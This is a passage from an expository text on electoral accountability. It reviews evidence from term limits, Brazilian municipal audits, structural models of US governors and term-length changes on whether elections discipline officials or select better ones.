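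Good types who turn bad make the trap easier to fall into, because even a successful replacement then helps only temporarily. In the numerical example from Levine and colleagues, voters stop removing corrupt officials once replacement costs more than 0.5. Just below that cost, they lose about 0.33 per period in the long run, half of it to bribes and half to replacements. Just above it, they lose 0.5 per period to bribes. Judged by the long-run average alone, replacement would be worthwhile up to a cost of 1, but voters stop earlier because they bear the cost immediately and benefit only later.

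Myerson proposes a federal system as a remedy. Provincial leaders who govern responsibly can build a reputation and become contenders for national office, so voters no longer have to choose between a bad leader and an unknown one. In terms of Kartik and colleagues' model, suppose p = 0.9 and opportunists in the provinces always shirk. A provincial leader with one Pass then has a reputation of 0.69. If replacing a leader lowers a short-lived voter's payoff by 0.25, the voter would still gain a net 0.44 by replacing a national leader who is certain to shirk with this provincial leader.

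The prospect of promotion may also persuade provincial opportunists to work. If they all did, voters would learn nothing about a candidate's type from a Pass, the candidate's reputation would return to 0.2, and replacing the national leader might again not be worthwhile. The provinces would at least be well governed. This fits Myerson's conclusion that democracy cannot be consistently frustrated at both levels, and he argues that the same protection applies when a country holds provincial elections first and national elections later.

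## What term limits, tenure and turnover show

Researchers can't observe effort any better than voters can, so they compare officials who hold the same job under different incentives. Term limits allow this comparison because a governor who can run again has something to lose by performing badly, while one in a last permitted term does not. If career concerns matter, performance should be worse in the last term. But officials in a last term have often already won re-election, so they may be better officials, which can offset the effect of their weaker incentives.

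### Performance in a last term

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors who faced a binding term limit with governors who could run again, from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending responded to the limit when the governor was a Democrat. They also found that the resulting fiscal cycle lowered state income while the limit was binding. But in a 2003 paper they extended the data to the mid-1990s and found that the effect had gradually disappeared. They suspected they had left out some variable.

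Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, think the missing variable was the number of terms a limit allowed. In the early post-war years, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. States then moved to two-term limits, until only Virginia still had a one-term limit. Like a governor limited to one term, a governor in the second of two terms cannot seek re-election, but he has already been re-elected once and has more experience.

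Fourteen states changed from one-term to two-term limits between 1965 and 1992, which allows two comparisons. First-term governors who can run again have stronger incentives than those who can't, but both groups have won the same number of elections. Second-term governors who can't run again have the same incentives as first-term governors who can't, but have won one more election. The table gives both differences relative to first-term governors who couldn't run again. The estimates use data from 1950 to 2000 (from 1973 for borrowing costs) and control for state trends and for economic and political conditions.

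| Outcome | First term, can run again (incentives) | Second term, cannot run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per head | −4.8% | −4.1% |
| Taxes per head | −3.9% | −3.0% |
| State borrowing cost, percentage points | −0.058 | −0.068 |
| Annual growth, percentage points | +0.66 | +0.45 |

All the differences favour the governors in the table if lower spending and taxes count as better performance, although the last growth figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. The differences also explain why the effect vanished. When most term-limited governors were in their only term, they spent nearly 5 per cent more than first-term governors who could run again. Once most were in a second term, the gap was only about 0.7 per cent. A researcher who treated all term-limited governors alike would conclude that incentives had stopped mattering, even if they mattered as much as before.

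Counting low spending as good performance is debatable. Alt and colleagues defend it with evidence that voters punish governors for rapid growth in spending and taxes, but voters who want better schools might judge differently. The estimates for economic growth avoid this problem. The states didn't change their rules at random, and some may have done so to keep a popular governor. Leaving out the governors in office at the time of the change makes most of the estimates larger. A job with two possible terms may also attract better candidates, which would inflate both columns and is harder to rule out. Governors' prior political experience rose by slightly less than two years after the change, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

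Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, use a measure closer to shirking. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan used the reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited funds involved in rigged procurement, diversion or over-invoicing. First-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less than second-term mayors, who could not run again immediately.

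An average municipality received about $2 million, and second-term mayors misappropriated about $55,000 more of it than first-term mayors did. These figures imply rates of roughly 10 per cent for second-term mayors and between 7 and 8 per cent for first-term mayors, so the prospect of re-election reduced corruption but left most of it in place.

The auditors visited municipalities drawn by lottery, but which of them had second-term mayors was not random, so Ferraz and Finan also compared towns where the incumbent mayor had narrowly won or lost re-election in 2000, which should otherwise be similar. In another test, they kept only those first-term mayors who later won re-election, so that both groups had shown they could do so. The result held in both tests. The second test may overstate the average effect, though, because behaving well helps a mayor win re-election, so the later winners had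 probably behaved better than other first-term mayors.

Mayors might also learn to steal as they gain experience. Ferraz and Finan can't exclude this, but they found the same gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors with equal political experience. The gap was larger where elections were competitive. If mayors were learning to steal, corruption and mismanagement should both have worsened, but mismanagement that voters were unlikely to notice did not follow the same pattern.

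They also found that the gap was 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media but small in those with local media or a public prosecutor. This fits the theory less well, since better information should strengthen the threat of losing an election and so might be expected to widen the gap. A possible explanation is that journalists and prosecutors also restrain mayors who can't run again, so the prospect of re-election makes less difference.

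Brazilian mayors who reach the term limit can also return to office after sitting out a term, and 12 per cent of those who were in a second term in 2001–2004 won again in 2008. Second-term mayors who hoped to return still had some reason to behave, so the estimate may be too low.

Re-election incentives also seem to affect how well mayors run programmes. The lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* describe de Janvry, Finan and Sadoulet's 2011 study of Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian scheme that paid families to keep children in school. The scheme reduced the dropout rate by about 6.7 percentage points on average across 236 municipalities, and by about two points more under first-term mayors than under second-term ones. As in the corruption study, mayors were not randomly assigned to their terms.

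Part of the decline in an official's last term may come from other people working less. Miller and Butler find that bureaucrats in US states work less and give less weight to the governor's preferences when the governor is term-limited than when the governor is new or running again. The differences are modest, but with them a governor could work as hard as before and achieve less.

### How much is effort and how much is selection

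Alt and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the incentive and competence effects they estimated were equal in size. But the competence effect combines selection with whatever governors learn on the job, and their design can't separate the two, so the result does not show that selection matters as much as effort.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, tried to separate effort from selection by estimating a complete model of voters and governors. The good and bad governors in their model correspond to Kartik and colleagues' good types and opportunists. They studied 93 governors limited to two terms, almost all of whom served between 1978 and 2014. They measured performance as the share of survey respondents who rated the governor's work excellent or good.

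In a simple comparison of monthly surveys, governors' approval was 0.7 points higher in first terms than in second terms, with a standard error of 2.3. Among governors who won re-election, approval was 5.8 points higher in the first term. This second comparison follows the same people across both terms, so differences in type cannot explain the gap. This pattern would be expected if weaker incentives and better selection in second terms offset each other in the full sample.

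The full model also lacks data on effort, so its estimates rely on patterns in the approval figures. If all governors were of one type, a re-elected governor's first-term approval would not predict his second-term approval, but the correlation between the two is 0.36. If bad governors never worked, changes in approval between terms would be symmetric around zero, but some governors suffered very large falls.

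From these patterns, Aruoba and colleagues estimate that 52 per cent of governors are good and that the prospect of re-election makes 27 per cent of the others work hard in their first term. Hard work raises expected approval from about 43 to 64 and the chance of re-election from 45 to 72 per cent. They then use these estimates to calculate what would happen under other conditions.

| | High effort in first terms | High effort in second terms | High effort overall | Voters' welfare compared with the estimated system |
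|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-term limit | 52% | no second term | 52% | −4.0% |
| Two-term limit, bad governors never work | 52% | 63% | 56% | −2.3% |
| Two-term limit, as estimated | 65% | 60% | 63% | 0 |
| Two-term limit, everyone works in the first term | 100% | 52% | 81% | +6.8% |

Voters gain from allowing a second term, and about two-thirds of the gain comes from effort. The table also shows that discipline weakens selection, since fewer governors work in their second term when more bad ones work in their first. The extra effort in the first term is still worth more to voters than the loss in the second.

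Moving from one term to two raises the share of governors working hard by 11 percentage points, less than a quarter of the increase needed for all of them to do so. Aruoba and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to election results that have little to do with performance. If voters could see effort perfectly but elections remained as unpredictable, only 42 per cent of bad governors would work hard in their first term, whereas all of them would if chance also played no part in the result.

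A governor whom people like for reasons unrelated to effort will look like a good type in this model. Aruoba and colleagues found no measurable sign of this problem, but even with many controls, their regression of approval on economic conditions explained less than half of the variation.

They also checked the model against 30 governors who were limited to one term. The model predicts an average approval of 54.0 for these governors, and their actual average was 55.3, which they consider remarkably close. However, the first-term governors in their main sample, who could run again, also averaged 55.3. The raw data therefore show no difference between the two groups, but the model predicts a 2.7-point difference. The standard error of the raw difference is also about 2.7 points, so the check neither confirms nor refutes the estimated effect of re-election.

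*Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities* (2022), another structural study, reaches a similar conclusion for mayors. It uses elections in large cities with two-term limits and a model in which mayors' effort and type are hidden and results are noisy. It reports large differences in performance between types of mayor, but attributes more of the total effect of elections to effort than to selection. In both studies, the split between effort and selection depends on the model being right about how officials respond to the vote.

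Selection can also work before anyone takes office, if voters can choose better officials than the basic model's random draw from the pool. Lierl (2017), in *Elections and Embezzlement*, tested whether they can in an experiment in rural Burkina Faso. Each of 472 groups received a budget of unknown size, which one member could embezzle. Some groups elected this member after ten minutes of conversation, while in others the member was chosen at random. Nobody could be re-elected, so career concerns could not explain any difference between the two kinds of group.

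Elections favoured more benevolent candidates, even among strangers, and citizens punished elected embezzlers more severely than randomly chosen ones. But citizens trusted elected decision makers too much, which offset these benefits unless the group could see the budget.

Even modest skill at choosing newcomers could matter in the long run. In the earlier search example, voters needed 70 periods on average to find a good type when one newcomer in five was good. If choosing well raised that share to three in ten, the search would take 45 periods on average. The experiment covered only one decision, so we can't infer from it whether voters have this skill in real elections.

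### Does effort fade with tenure?

If incentives fade as voters learn an official's ability, effort should fall gradually over a long career. But most of the evidence covers no more than two terms.

Among the re-elected governors in Aruoba and colleagues' study, approval fell by about two points on average between the first and second terms, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The distribution of changes is lopsided, with very large falls for a few governors. In Holmström's model, all managers reduce their effort by the same amount at the same tenure, so this pattern better fits a mixture of types, in which some governors stop trying once they have won their last election. That reading is uncertain because the estimated model produces a much less lopsided distribution than the data, and scandals or recessions could explain some of the largest falls.

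Alt and colleagues find a competence effect, which suggests that officials become better with tenure when incentives stay the same. But the officials they compare face no further election, so the comparison doesn't show whether a long record weakens the incentive to win one.

States without term limits would provide a better test. Alt and colleagues use six of them (Connecticut, Idaho, Illinois, New York, Utah and Washington) and compare second-term governors who can run again with second-term governors in five other states who can't. This is closer to the indefinite career in the theory. However, their categories distinguish only first terms from second terms, so they would not show a decline between a governor's second term and his fourth, which is the kind the theory predicts.

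Aruoba and colleagues also describe a 2017 model by Sieg and Yoon. In that model, a two-term limit generally leaves voters worse off than unlimited re-election, by up to 6 per cent, except when voters tire strongly enough of politicians who stay for many terms. Sieg and Yoon assume that a governor's first term fully reveals his competence, so their model can't show incentives fading gradually as voters learn.

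### Do officials with good records lose?

Voters respond to evidence about incumbents. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared Brazilian municipalities audited before an election with others audited after it. Publishing the audits reduced incumbents' chances of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more where there was a local radio station. Voters would produce this result whether they were judging mayors' performance or trying to select good types, because a mayor's corruption is both a failure of performance and evidence about his type.

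Voters may have trusted their mayors too much before the audits, as the citizens in Lierl's experiment did, and this could help explain the size of the average fall. If voters' beliefs had been accurate, good news would have balanced bad news on average. Incumbents could still have lost support overall, however, if many had been only just popular enough to win.

In Kartik and colleagues' bad equilibrium, unlike in ordinary selection, voters sometimes remove an official whose reputation is better than a newcomer's. To find such cases, a researcher needs a measure of reputation that doesn't come from the vote itself. Aruoba and colleagues use approval ratings, which nearly meet this requirement. They estimate that first-term approval averages 64 for governors who work hard and 43 for those who don't. Of the governors with approval above 64, 15.4 per cent did not get a second term, while 30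 per cent of those below 43 did.

Some popular governors therefore leave office early, but this is weak evidence for the bad equilibrium. The groups are small, and Aruoba and colleagues count a governor who does not run again as having lost. They argue that such governors usually expected defeat, which is less convincing for the popular ones, who may have left for a better job. An able challenger or a national swing against a party can also defeat a good governor, even if no norm requires his removal. Aruoba and colleagues' model treats all such influences as chance, and even a governor with the highest approval has only about an 80 per cent probability of winning.

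Other researchers ask whether holding office helps or hurts a candidate. Kartik and Van Weelden list studies that find an advantage in the United States, Canada, Britain, Western Europe and Japan, and others, including Klašnja and Titiunik's 2017 study, that find a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe. Ferraz and Finan note that Brazilian voters have re-elected only 40 per cent of mayors since a second consecutive term became possible in 2000, although more than 73 per cent of mayors run again. These rates alone can't measure a disadvantage, because mayors who run again may differ from those who don't, but they show that incumbents there often lose.

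An incumbency disadvantage might mean that voters remove officials despite favourable reputations, since incumbents should be better than newcomers on average if they have survived some selection. But the disadvantage could also have several other causes. Office may corrupt people, making incumbents worse than newcomers, or voters may blame incumbents for bad luck.

A two-term limit can also put incumbents at a disadvantage, as in Kartik and Van Weelden's model, because voters expect officials to slacken in their last term. Voters may therefore remove an official with a favourable reputation, even if nobody believes that a failed official will shirk. As a test of this explanation, Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that heavier sanctions for corruption should raise re-election rates, presumably because voters would have less to fear from an official's last term.

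Nor would the absence of a disadvantage rule out the bad equilibrium, which can have the same re-election rate as full effort.

### Are frequent elections good for performance?

The evidence on term length is hard to interpret, but it seems to contradict Barro's arithmetic, which suggested that shorter terms give voters more control.

Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length*, used data from 1937 to 2008 to study US states that switched at different dates from two-year to four-year terms for governors. The longer terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. The effect was concentrated where incumbents expected strong competition. In Barro's model, officials want to spend more than voters do, so on that view the lower spending means that governors became better disciplined when they faced voters half as often.

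Yet much of the reduction came from current spending and federal grants. Ferraz and Finan treat attracting federal money as a sign that a mayor is working, and found that mayors who could be re-elected attracted more of it. By their standard, fewer grants would count against longer terms. We can't tell whether the governors became more careful or less active without a measure of the services residents received.

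Studying legislators avoids the question of how much a government should spend. Aruoba and colleagues cite a study by Dal Bó and Rossi of two occasions when term lengths in the Argentine Congress were set at random. Legislators with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had more time to benefit from their effort. Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence about term length, but it comes from legislators, who individually affect results less than an executive does.

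Voters also have more evidence to judge an official by after a longer term. In the governors' approval figures, if voters treat approval above the midpoint between 43 and 64 as a Pass, the estimated noise implies a signal precision of about 0.85 for a full term. If luck is independent from year to year, halving the term would lower precision to about 0.77. Suppose an official's discount factor is 0.85 over four years, and so about 0.92 over two. A performance test could then keep him working at an effort cost of up to 0.69 with four-year terms but only 0.63 with two-year terms, because voting twice as often does not make up for the poorer evidence at each vote.

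None of these studies isolates the effect of replacing an official. Changing the term length affects both how often voters judge an incumbent and how often they remove one. Part of the competence effect in Alt and colleagues' study may come from experience, which voters lose whenever they replace someone. In the basic model this loss is part of the replacement cost c, but the study's design does not measure it.

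### What a last term cannot reveal

Term-limit studies compare officials who can run once more with officials who cannot run again. The theory of an indefinite career is about an official who always has another election ahead, and the incentives can be quite different.

The governors' estimates give an idea of how different. Take the chances of re-election as 72 per cent after hard work and 45 per cent otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.85 per term. Under a two-term limit, an opportunist will work in his first term if the effort cost κ is below 0.85 × 0.27, or about 0.23. If there were no limit and the chances stayed the same, he would work in every term as long as κ was below

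0.85 × 0.27/(1 − 0.85 × 0.45) ≈ 0.37.

If elections depended only on whether he passed the test, the figure would rise to 0.69. An opportunist with κ = 0.3 would therefore shirk throughout a two-term career but work throughout an indefinite one. In a study of two-term governors, he would count as someone elections fail to discipline. The study also could not establish whether the full-effort condition holds for him, because his behaviour shows only that his effort cost is above 0.23.

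Term limits also conceal the removals that would reveal the bad equilibrium. Departing officials must still have the same reputation as newcomers on average, but a two-term limit removes many whose reputations are better than that. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that about 39 per cent of governors who fail to win a second term are good types, compared with 60 per cent of those who reach the limit. The average across both groups is 52 per cent, the same as among newcomers, even though voters need not reject anyone they think highly of.

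Voters under a two-term limit also judge each official only once, so a researcher can't compare how voters treat early failures with how they treat failures that follow a success. That comparison distinguishes the bad equilibrium from full effort. States without limits could provide it, but they may have too few officials, and the officials' results may be too noisy, for a clear answer.

The models used to interpret the data are a further obstacle. Alt and colleagues consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises, which leaves out the kind that supports endless shirking. They acknowledge that Meirowitz (2007) and Schwabe (2009) found equilibria in which some players randomise and voters do not select good types. Aruoba and colleagues combine governors from 32 states in one set of estimates. If some of those states had a norm of full effort and others had the bad norm, much of the difference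 between them would appear as chance.
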